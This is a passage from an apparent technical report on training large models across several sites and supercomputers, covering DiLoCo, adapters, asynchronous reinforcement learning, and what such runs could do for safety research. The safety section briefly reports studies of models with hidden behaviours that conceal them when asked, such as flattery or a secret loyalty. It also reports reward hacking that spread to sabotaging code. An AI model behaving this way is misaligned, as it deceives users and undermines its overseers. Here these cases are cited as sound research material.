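Most of these obstacles arise because the machines are managed separately. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in China in which researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a defence university trained a 100-billion-parameter model on up to nine clusters. The clusters had over 10,000 AI chips of several types. The method resembles DiLoCo with a central synchroniser. Each cluster sends its outer gradient when it is ready, and the synchroniser limits the influence of abnormal gradients.

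Coordination between the clusters added less than 6% to the training time. Over 33 days, the clusters had 41 failures, 31 of them in one newly built cluster, and the set of participating clusters changed six times. The run continued despite mixed chips, unreliable machines and changing membership, at a scale far larger than any tried on public supercomputers. The 6% covers only time, so the model may also have learned less from each token than it would have in one cluster.

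A provider that runs all the clusters can decide when each one joins and what may pass between them, but researchers who use national supercomputers have to ask a different institution for each permission.

### A model of 1 trillion parameters on JUPITER alone

A large public training project in Europe has chosen to use a single supercomputer. In June 2026, a group led by the Italian company Domyn won a competition to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The competition required the model to have at least 400 billion parameters.

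*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports the consortium's first speed tests on Germany's JUPITER. The tests used a mixture-of-experts model with 952 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. One copy of the model occupied 384 GPUs. At first each GPU processed 90 tokens a second, but software changes raised this to about 1,300.

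Much of the gain came from sending less data between nodes. In JUPITER, the link between a GPU and its neighbouring CPU is 36 times faster than the GPU's connection to other nodes, so the consortium moved stored activations into CPU memory. It also rearranged the weights among the GPUs so that the Muon optimiser could do most of its work without exchanging data, and freed another 14 GB or so of memory on each GPU.

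At the new speed, one copy would process about 0.5 million tokens a second and take around 230 days to process 10 trillion tokens. Ten copies, on a sixth of JUPITER's GPUs, could do it in about 23 days if working together didn't slow them down. JUPITER serves hundreds of projects, so getting that many GPUs for that long may be harder than using them efficiently.

The software changes made training 14 times faster, whereas a second machine of the same size could at best double the speed. A team with access to one large machine should probably make full use of it first, especially since a joint run would need the same improvements at every site.

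To join this project, a second site would need several hundred GPUs with a similar amount of memory for each copy of the model. With DiLoCo, each exchange would carry 1.9 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which would take 25 minutes over a line of 10 gigabits per second. At 4 bits per weight, it would take about 6 minutes.

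## Are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Fine-tuning is short, and it can often train a small add-on to the model instead of all the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Most of the work is making the attempts, which sites can do without communicating with each other.

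### Fine-tuning all the weights

A model with 32 billion parameters has 64 GB of weights at 2 bytes per parameter. Sending them once takes 51 seconds at 10 gigabits per second and about 8.5 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. A DiLoCo exchange is as large in fine-tuning as in pre-training, but a fine-tuning run needs far fewer exchanges because it uses far less text. The run on four American supercomputers had eight rounds.

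Many fine-tuning runs are too short to need a second site. With 400 H100s at an MFU of 33%, one site would process about 690,000 tokens a second with this model and finish 1 billion tokens in 24 minutes. A second site could save at most 12 minutes, and a job might wait longer than that in the queue. Joint fine-tuning makes more sense if each site has few GPUs or if the data can't leave its site.

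Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* compares two fine-tuning runs of the same 36-billion-parameter model. One used AdamW in a single cluster, and the other used DisTrO, the company's own low-communication optimiser, on 24 nodes connected over the internet. The distributed run processed 144,000 tokens a second and overlapped all its communication with computation. Its model also scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The two runs used different optimisers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance, but it shows no sign of harm.

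### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small set of extra weights that training changes while the original weights stay frozen. For a weight matrix *W* with *a* rows and *b* columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* with *a* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *b* columns. The model then uses

*W* + *B* × *A*

in place of *W*, usually with a constant in front of the product. The number *r* is the rank. The adapter has *r* × (*a* + *b*) numbers, while the full matrix has *a* × *b*. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 and a rank of 64, that is 0.66 million instead of 26 million.

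Qwen2.5 32B has 64 layers with seven large matrices each, and the rows and columns of those seven add up to 131,072. An adapter for all of them therefore has 64 × 131,072 × *r* numbers:

| What a site sends, at 2 bytes per number | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 64 GB | 51 s | 512 s |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.07 GB | 0.9 s | 8.6 s |
| Adapter of rank 16 | 0.27 GB | 0.2 s | 2.1 s |

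If a training step takes several seconds, two sites could average the adapter's gradient at every step, even on the 10-gigabit line. The replicas would then not drift apart, so the sites would not need DiLoCo.

When sites train their adapters separately, averaging *A* and *B* individually can introduce an error, because the product of the averages may differ from the average of the products. Suppose *B* and *A* are single numbers, 1 and 3 at one site and 3 and 1 at the other. Both products are 3, but the averaged factors are 2 and 2, which multiply to 4. Combining the adapters after short rounds of training keeps this error small.

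Adapters also save memory, since frozen weights need no gradients or optimiser state. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model takes 512 GB, not counting activations, while the rank-64 adapter takes about 73 GB. Every site must still hold all the original weights.

Training only adapters limits what the model can learn. An adapter of rank 64 can change each matrix along only 64 directions, and any part of the model without an adapter stays the same. *Train High, Ship Low* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) cites earlier findings that very low ranks are enough for some reinforcement learning but not for some fine-tuning or continued pre-training. In the paper's own test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned logic puzzles with feedback from a larger model. It solved 83.2% of new puzzles at least once in four tries with rank 64, 82.0% with rank 8, and 78.0% with rank 1. Teaching a model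 a new language would probably require training all the weights.

### One round of asynchronous reinforcement learning

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some sites generate attempts while another site updates the model. A round goes as follows:

1. The training site publishes its current weights, and the generating sites download them.
2. Each generating site gives the model a set of problems and lets it write several attempts at each.
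3. A scorer grades every attempt, for instance by checking the final answer or running tests on a piece of code.
4. The generating sites send the attempts and scores to the training site.
5. The training site compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. It changes the weights so that better attempts become more probable and worse ones less.
6. It publishes the new weights. The other sites have meanwhile kept generating with the old ones.

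Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each score gives +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Generation takes up most of the GPU time, although it needs less arithmetic per token than training. As Epoch AI explains, its speed depends on memory. The model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to reread the weights from memory for each one. Many attempts also go to waste because every other attempt at the same problem got the same score.

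Generating attempts doesn't require a fast link between sites because each attempt is independent of the others. The results are also small: 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take up only 0.16 GB at 4 bytes per token. The only large transfer is sending the model weights from the training site to the sites that generate attempts. The training site still needs a tightly connected cluster because its GPUs exchange data at every step.

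### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by updating it on the company's own cluster while volunteers' computers around the world generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems. In each round, the cluster made eight weight updates using 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the model.

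The weights, 62 GB in all, went out through relay servers at about 0.6 gigabits a second. Prime Intellect ran two main experiments, which differed in the length of the answers:

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to all generating machines | 14 min | 14 min |
| Collecting a full batch of checked attempts after that | 22 min | 29 min |
| Updating the model | 22 min | 21 min |

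Getting from a new set of weights to a full batch of attempts took 36 to 43 minutes, roughly the time the cluster needed for two rounds of updates. The cluster therefore trained on attempts from weights two rounds old, and its GPUs hardly ever had to wait.

The model itself improved only a little. It started from QwQ-32B, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning:

| | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
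|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The training was also meant to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but the runs were too short for it to learn this. The results show that the system works at this size, but they don't show whether the model learned as much as it could have, because Prime Intellect did not repeat the run in a single cluster.

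### How old can the weights be?

Attempts generated with old weights are less useful because they reflect what an earlier version of the model would have done. Training methods correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was generated. Very large ratios can ruin a training run, so the methods cap them. Jaghouar and colleagues found that the usual method left some ratios uncapped, which made training collapse, particularly with larger models. Adding the missing cap made training much more stable.

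Before the main INTELLECT-2 run, tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters showed no visible harm from attempts up to four rounds old. In *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters still learned well from attempts up to six steps old, but training diverged at 11. Some projects are stricter. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run that discarded every attempt more than one weight update old. These limits are hard to compare because a round of INTELLECT-2 contains eight updates. The safe delay probably also depends on the learning rate and the model, so each project would have to test for its own limit.

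Song and colleagues also give a rule for how much generation it takes to keep the training site busy. If the training site needs *R* attempts and a time *T* per step, publishes new weights every κ steps, and needs a time *D* to distribute them, the generating sites must together produce at least

κ × *R* / (κ × *T* − *D*)

attempts per unit of time. The rule assumes that they generate nothing while the weights are on their way. With the figures for shorter answers from INTELLECT-2, *R* is 4,096, *T* is 22 minutes and *D* is 14 minutes:

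| | Attempts needed per minute |
|---|---|
| New weights after every round | 512 |
| New weights after every second round | 273 |
| New weights after every round, sent 50 times faster | 189 |

Slow transfers can therefore more than double the number of GPUs a project needs for generation. Sending out updated weights less often helps, but it means that older versions of the model generate the attempts.

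### Sending only the weights that changed

Sending only the weights that changed can make a transfer 50 times faster over the same line. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay exactly the same from one update to the next, and over 98% are still the same after eight updates.

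Rounding explains this. The training site keeps its weights at 32 bits, but the model computes with 16-bit copies, which lose any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.01 must therefore change by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit copy changes. Reinforcement learning uses such small learning rates that one update typically moves a weight by about 0.000003, so this takes about 13 updates in the same direction.

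The training site can therefore send only the new values and their positions, and the generating sites still get exactly the right weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced a transfer from 14 GB to 0.14 GB. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar reductions, by factors of 60 to 101, for models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

At the same ratio, an update for the 32-billion-parameter model would shrink from 64 GB to 0.64 GB. That is smaller than the rank-64 adapter, and nearly all of the adapter's numbers change at every step. In reinforcement learning, adapters therefore mainly save memory. If even an adapter is too large for the connection, the training site can send a compressed gradient and let the generating sites repeat the optimiser's step. Li and colleagues used this method to cut the traffic to 1.6% of the adapter's size, and the model still solved 81.6%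 of the logic puzzles, down from 83.2%.

These savings matter most where supercomputers' closed networks slow transfers. The test between Leonardo and Karolina reached half a gigabit a second. At that speed, 64 GB would take 17 minutes and 0.64 GB about 10 seconds. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a layout that would suit such sites. One relay in each region receives the changes and passes them to nearby machines, so the long-distance line carries each update only once per region.

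### Larger runs since INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-3* describes Prime Intellect's next model, a larger mixture-of-experts model with over 100 billion parameters. But according to Epoch AI, the company trained it centrally.

The largest published run across distant sites appears to be that of Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with GPUs in three regions, including clusters in the United States and Europe that generated attempts at tasks. After every step, the training cluster uploaded the model's changes to cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them. The clusters therefore did not need a direct connection to each other. The lack of such a connection is the main obstacle to training across public supercomputers.

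The report puts the changes at a few gigabytes per step. Fireworks AI ran the generation, and its *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* gives a higher average of 20.3 GiB, in an example where the full model is 1,024 GiB. Even that would take only about 17 seconds to send at 10 gigabits a second. Distributing an update around the world took a few minutes in total.

Several services failed partly or completely during the run without stopping the training. When a generating site drops out, the run loses only that site's capacity, so queues and maintenance disrupt training less than in a DiLoCo run where all sites must wait for each other. However, if the training site stops, the model stops improving.

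Differences in hardware and software between sites can cause subtler errors. The same weights can give slightly different probabilities on the generating and training machines, and in a mixture-of-experts model they can activate different experts. Cursor had the generating clusters send back which experts they had used, so that the training cluster could use nearly all the same ones. Prime Intellect recomputed all the probabilities on its own cluster.

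If one site is too small to compute the updates, several can compute them together using DiLoCo. Miahi and Belilovsky showed that this works for reinforcement learning, with eight inner steps per round. A version that sends only changes large enough to alter the 16-bit weights, and saves the rest for later, matched ordinary DiLoCo on four models. For the largest, with 7 billion parameters, it cut the data each site sent per round from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB.

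### Does pre-training with DiLoCo harm later fine-tuning?

A model from a joint pre-training run would be of little use if it then failed to learn from fine-tuning. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found exactly this problem. They used nanochat, a compact open-source program that takes a small chatbot through every stage of training. Their model had about 550 million parameters, and the DiLoCo runs used eight workers, with *H* = 100 in pre-training and *H* = 30 in the two stages of fine-tuning. A third, hybrid run used DiLoCo only for pre-training. The scores after fine-tuning were:

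| | Data parallelism throughout | DiLoCo throughout | DiLoCo, then data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.0% | 24.3% | 26.0% |
| GSM8K | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval, programming | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

On the two multiple-choice tests, both models pre-trained with DiLoCo did about as well as guessing. Acker and colleagues suggest that the workers' internal representations diverge during the long rounds and that averaging causes damage that later training can't repair.

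A simpler explanation is that the DiLoCo model was already much worse before fine-tuning. It scored 0.179 on a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 0.207 for data parallelism, and its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. Charles and colleagues found a loss gap of only about 0.045 with the same model size and number of replicas. They used *H* = 30, but raising the number of inner steps from 30 to 120 added less than 0.03 in the model-merging study. Acker and colleagues took their settings from earlier work, which may have suited nanochat badly. Even the data-parallel model was only 8 points above guessing on MMLU, so a somewhat weaker one could easily have learned nothing measurable.

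*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the opposite result for its 5-billion-parameter models. The DiLoCo model, trained with eight replicas and *H* = 24, matched the data-parallel model before fine-tuning. Afterwards it scored lower on MMLU-Pro, higher on GSM8K, and slightly higher on a multilingual test (43.3 against 42.3) and HumanEval (22.6 against 22.0). In response to the nanochat study, Google's researchers point out that its DiLoCo model had fallen behind in pre-training and that fine-tuning does not close such a gap.

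The two teams therefore agree that fine-tuning won't fix a poorly pre-trained model. They disagree about whether DiLoCo does damage that pre-training scores don't reveal, and the larger experiment is better evidence because its models started out equal. The lower MMLU-Pro score could still reflect a small effect, though, and Google's rounds were only a quarter as long as those in the nanochat study. A project that plans rounds of 100 steps could test for damage partway through pre-training by fine-tuning a saved copy of its model and comparing it with an ordinary model that had the same loss before fine-tuning.

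## What could several national machines do together for AI safety research?

A tenth of the capacity of four national supercomputers for three months would be enough to train a large model, but about a sixth of the largest one would also be enough. Most safety research also needs many separate runs, which can be split across several machines without exchanging weights.

### Four machines at 10% each

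Suppose JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland, Isambard-AI in the United Kingdom and MareNostrum 5 in Spain each give a project 10% of their GPUs for 90 days. All four use Nvidia's H100 or the closely related GH200. Ciccone measured 336 trillion operations a second per GPU at an MFU of 34%, which puts the peak at 989 trillion, or roughly 10¹⁵. At an MFU of 33%, one GPU performs

0.33 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

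in 90 days.

| | GPUs | 10% share | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 2,354 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Alps | 10,752 | 1,075 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 545 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| MareNostrum 5 | 4,480 | 448 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Together | 44,216 | 4,422 | 11.3 × 10²⁴ |

The figure for JUPITER comes from TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*, which lists 4,801,344 cores in November 2026, with 204 cores for each GH200. The figure for Alps comes from CSCS, the centre that runs it, the one for Isambard-AI from the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, and the one for MareNostrum 5 from Ciccone.

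The four shares add up to about 9.6 million GPU-hours, 38 times BOOM's grant. A request that large would have a precedent, because OpenEuroLLM obtained slightly more on its four machines.

An MFU of 33% may be too high. BOOM reached it with a dense model on 400 GPUs, and larger groups of GPUs usually lose more time to communication. The speed Simpson reports for the mixture-of-experts model on JUPITER corresponds to about 26%, counting only the arithmetic that involves the weights. At 26%, every total in this section would fall by about a fifth. MareNostrum 5 limited BOOM's jobs to 400 GPUs, so a project would need an exception to use 448 in one job.

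### What remains after the losses

These totals leave out downtime and the extra-compute factor, which is between 1.05 and 1.25 for four sites of equal size. This estimate uses 1.15, but the range may not fit this group exactly because JUPITER would supply more than half of the computing.

If each site runs 90% of the time and the others carry on without it when it stops, the useful computation is

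11.3 × 10²⁴ × 0.9 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations

JUPITER's share alone would provide 5.4 × 10²⁴, because it needs no extra-compute factor. The other three machines therefore raise the number of GPUs by 88% but the useful total by only 63%.

Most of this gain comes from Alps. JUPITER and Alps together, with a factor of 1.05 for two sites, would provide 7.5 × 10²⁴. Adding Isambard-AI and MareNostrum 5 would provide another 1.4 × 10²⁴ but would double the number of grants, logins and software installations.

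The result depends heavily on how the run deals with absent sites. The next table gives useful operations, in units of 10²⁴, and assumes that the queues and stoppages at different sites are independent:

| | JUPITER alone | Four sites, run continues without absent ones | Four sites, all must be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved nodes, each site runs 90% of the time | 5.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| 72-hour jobs, each after 10 hours in the queue | 5.3 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
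| 24-hour jobs, each after 10 hours in the queue | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |

With plain DiLoCo, which needs every site, the four machines would do little more than JUPITER alone in the second case and much less in the third. A joint run like this therefore needs either reservations or a method that tolerates missing sites, such as Decoupled DiLoCo.

The connections between sites would be a smaller problem. At 20 training tokens per weight, 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations would train a model with about 270 billion parameters. With a joint batch of 20 million tokens, 100 inner steps would take about 37 minutes. Sending the outer gradient, which is 135 GB at 4 bits per weight, would take under two minutes at 10 gigabits a second, if the sites can get that speed between their compute nodes.

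### Would a larger share of one machine be better?

A project could match the joint run on JUPITER alone by using 3,845 GPUs for the same 90 days, which is 16% of the machine instead of 10%, or by keeping the 10% share and training for 147 days. Either way, it would deal with only one queue and one set of software, and could use ordinary data parallelism.

Switzerland has already given a single project more than a 10% share of its national machine. According to a session description from the ISC supercomputing conference, Swiss researchers pre-trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 40% of Alps' GH200 chips. That is about 4,300 GPUs, nearly as many as a 10% share of all four machines combined. The training data was 15 trillion tokens, according to Ciccone's slides. Training on that much data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than a 10% share of JUPITER could perform in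 90 days.

Granting such a share is as much a political decision as a technical one. The machine-learning cluster, one of several on Alps, has about 4,800 GPUs by CSCS's count, so the Swiss model would have filled most of it. The consortium building Europe's large open model will also want a good part of JUPITER. The supply of large machines is growing slowly. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) announces only one further European machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, for 2027.

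A project should therefore ask for 16% of JUPITER before it asks for 10% of each of four machines. The joint run makes sense if every operator will give 10% but no more. It may also suit governments that each want their own machine to take part, but that policy reason does not make the training cheaper.

### How far is this from the frontier?

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The joint run would reach about 9% of that amount. Many of the models used considerably less, according to a statement from Anthropic quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so the joint run would come closer to those. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

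The strongest models may well be among the exceptions. A commenter on the same post uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5, which would be 34 times the joint run. Used in full, the four machines would need about 90 days to perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, before any losses. They have 44,216 GPUs between them, while the two largest AI data centres hold the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

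A public project that used 10²⁵ operations would probably train a weaker model than a leading company could with the same number. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and companies keep many of these secret.

The joint run would be about 20 times larger than the distributed run that trained Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The four shares would together manage 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, while Epoch AI found that the largest active network for training over the internet managed 9 × 10¹⁷ at the end of 2025. The Chinese run on up to nine clusters may have come closer to the joint run's size, with over 10,000 chips for 33 days.

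The run would also come close to a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of such models have extra duties. The law counts all operations performed, with no deduction for inefficient training, so at 90% running time the four sites would be just over the threshold, at 1.02 × 10²⁵. The Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, but a project that wants others to use its model would need legal advice early. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

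### Which safety research needs a joint run?

Safety research usually takes less computing than training frontier models, as Anthropic notes in figures that Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) summarises. During one week in July 2026, 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The need for several machines depends on the kind of research:

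| Kind of research | Suitable arrangement | When a joint run would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating open-weight models | separate jobs at each site | hardly ever |
| Studying a model's internals | one machine, close to the stored data | hardly ever |
| Building test models with known flaws | separate jobs at each site | if training data cannot leave its site |
| Reinforcement-learning studies | separate jobs, or one site that trains while others generate attempts | if generation needs more GPUs than one site has |
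| Pre-training on filtered data | one machine for each pair of models | if the question concerns models too large for any single grant |

#### Evaluations

Evaluating an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, means giving it many tasks and scoring the results, which can take a lot of computing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises by the number of tokens an AI agent needed to solve them. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. An evaluation with a fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and may understate what a model can do.

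Giving a model ten attempts at each of these 289 tasks, with 10 million tokens per attempt, would take about 8,000 GPU-hours if each GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second. MareNostrum 5's share alone could do this in 18 hours. The attempts are independent, so each site can take some of the tasks and send back only the transcripts. Isambard-AI is an obvious place for this work. The British minister who welcomed the machine listed the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, among its future users, according to ITPro's *Isambard-AI, the UK’s most powerful and sustainable supercomputer*.

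#### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025), a large example, is a set of tools that break the activations of the open Gemma 3 models (up to 27 billion parameters) into parts people can interpret. Building them required storing about 110 petabytes of data.

At 10 gigabits a second, moving that much data between two sites would take almost three years. The GPUs that analyse the activations should therefore be in the same building as the ones that produce them. Several sites can still share the work by studying different models or different layers, since each site needs only the weights and the text to run its own copy of the model.

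#### Test models with known flaws

Researchers need models with known flaws to test whether an auditing method can detect a dangerous model. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery of its users or a secret political loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked.

Such models take little compute to train. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine hours on a single node with four GPUs. With a low-rank adapter, the job would fit in the memory of one JUPITER node. Fifty-six such jobs would need about 500 node-hours. They could run in any order at any site, so a joint run would only add waiting time.

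#### Reinforcement learning

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took a model that had learned about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other situations, for instance by attempting to sabotage code.

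Research of this kind needs many variants, with different tasks, rewards and random seeds, so separate jobs are again the natural choice for models that fit on one site's share. For a very large model, one site could update the weights while others generate attempts. In INTELLECT-2, generation took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates. JUPITER's 2,354 GPUs are 4.3 times as many as Isambard-AI's 545, so JUPITER could generate the attempts while Isambard-AI updates the weights.

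Reinforcement learning may also be a better use of the machines than pre-training a larger model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Researchers who want to study the behaviour of capable models can start from an existing open-weight model and use the machines for reinforcement learning.

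#### Pre-training on filtered data

Pre-training is the best reason for a joint run, because some questions require control over all of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models resisted learning this material even when fine-tuned on 300 million tokens of it, but they could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

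Training each of these models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. JUPITER's share could train one model in eight hours and MareNostrum 5's share could do it in less than two days, so repeating the study would not require a joint run.

The open question is whether filtering works as well for much larger models, which might piece together the missing knowledge from harmless text or from the few documents the filter missed. A fair test needs two models of the same size, one trained on filtered text and one on everything, and so each gets only half the computing. The next table shows how large the models in such a pair could be, at 20 tokens per weight and 90% running time:

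| Where the pair trains | Useful operations per model | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER's share | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 billion |
| Alps' share | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 102 billion |
| Isambard-AI's share | 6.3 × 10²³ | 72 billion |
| MareNostrum 5's share | 5.2 × 10²³ | 66 billion |
| All four in a joint run | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 192 billion |

The joint run would train a model only 28% larger than JUPITER could train alone, since the trainable size grows with the square root of the computation. If the sites worked separately, the same grants would produce four pairs of models instead of one. The sites could choose different sizes and measure whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow, which would be impossible with a single pair. Even the smallest models would be nearly ten times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

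If the filtered model were trained on JUPITER and the unfiltered one on the other three machines, whose shares add up to nearly the same number of GPUs, only the unfiltered model would be trained with DiLoCo. Nobody could then tell whether a difference between the models came from the filter or from the training method.

### Would the findings hold for ordinary models?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a safety finding on a DiLoCo-trained model also holds for a model trained in the usual way. Existing comparisons use loss and benchmark scores, and two models can match on both but reach their answers differently.

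The risk depends on the kind of finding. If researchers train both models of a pair with DiLoCo and only one behaves dangerously, DiLoCo alone cannot explain the difference. The result would mislead only if DiLoCo changed the effect of the filter. Claims about a model's internal structure are less secure, because Acker and colleagues suspected that averaging damages internal representations, and Google did not examine those representations in its larger experiment.

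Rare knowledge is a plausible weak point. Suppose a dangerous fact appears in only one document, and only site A trains on it. The document changes site A's replica, and averaging over four sites cuts that change to a quarter. The outer momentum then adds to the change over the following rounds. In data parallelism, the document's gradient is averaged with all the others before AdamW rescales it. It isn't clear which method makes the model remember the fact better. This matters for filtering, where a few missed documents may determine the result.

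Researchers could test with little compute whether DiLoCo changes how well a model recalls facts from its training text. They would invent some facts, plant each one in the text a known number of times, and train two small models on it, one with DiLoCo and one with data parallelism. If both models recall the same facts about equally well, there is less reason to worry about a difference in the larger run.

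Ordinary runs that start from different random weights also produce different models, so the comparison needs a baseline for that variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) provides fifty pre-training runs for measuring it, with ten random seeds at each of five small model sizes. If a DiLoCo model differs from an ordinary one no more than two ordinary models differ from each other, a finding should carry over about as well as it would between two ordinary runs. If the difference is larger, the project can still study its model but should present the results as results about DiLoCo.

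Differences in scale and later training probably matter more than DiLoCo. A public model with 200 billion parameters and little reinforcement learning may be a poor guide to a commercial model that had much more, wherever they were trained.

### Can anyone repeat an asynchronous run exactly?

Repeating a training run exactly is useful when a model suddenly shows a strange behaviour. Researchers can go back to a copy saved before that point, change one thing and see whether the behaviour still appears. This only works if the run without the change comes out the same every time.

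Even a single cluster doesn't guarantee identical results when a computation is repeated, because computers round after every addition and the order of the additions matters. With 32-bit numbers, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when added from left to right. If the computer adds the 1 to −100,000,000 first, the sum rounds back to −100,000,000 and the total is 0. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Software can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation.

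Synchronous DiLoCo is repeatable if each site keeps its software, number of GPUs and order of text fixed, and the sites combine their outer gradients in a fixed order. Over 90 days, an operator may update the software or replace nodes, so a project would have to record every such change.

In an asynchronous run, timing also affects the result. A few milliseconds of network delay can determine whether a site's contribution arrives before the synchroniser closes the grace window. If it arrives late, the shared weights differ from what they would have been, and every later step builds on that difference. Running the same program again would therefore produce a different model.

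A detailed log could solve this. For every outer step, the synchroniser would record which sites contributed, how many steps and tokens each had completed, and what weight each received. Each site would record the inner step at which it switched to the new version. A later run could then take the timing of each exchange from the log instead of the clock. For the 270-billion-parameter model, with ten fragments and *H* = 100, the log would cover about 35,000 exchanges in 90 days, so the file would be small.

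One machine could replay a short stretch of the run from the log on its own by training the four replicas in turn, round by round. It would help that all four machines use the same generation of Nvidia GPUs, though researchers would still have to rule out small differences in rounding. A run that included LUMI's AMD chips would be much harder to reproduce on another machine.

For reinforcement learning, the project should also keep the attempts, their scores and the order in which they arrived, so that the training site can repeat its updates without generating the attempts again. At 0.16 GB per round, 1,000 rounds of attempts would fill only 160 GB.

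Logs can't show whether a result would hold with a different random seed, so a project that uses its whole grant on one 90-day run can't find out. It could instead set aside a tenth of its computing for smaller runs with several seeds, and train half of them with data parallelism. On the four machines, a tenth would be about 10²⁴ operations, enough to train about 40 models of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*.

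## What must the participating countries trust each other with?

In a joint run, each country gives the others a copy of the model, or part of it, and relies on them not to spoil it. What a site gets to see depends on the training method:

| | Model weights | Other sites' contributions | Other sites' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo with a central synchroniser | whole model | only the average, though the synchroniser sees each one | none |
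| DiLoCo with direct exchange, as in SparseLoCo | whole model | each one separately | none |
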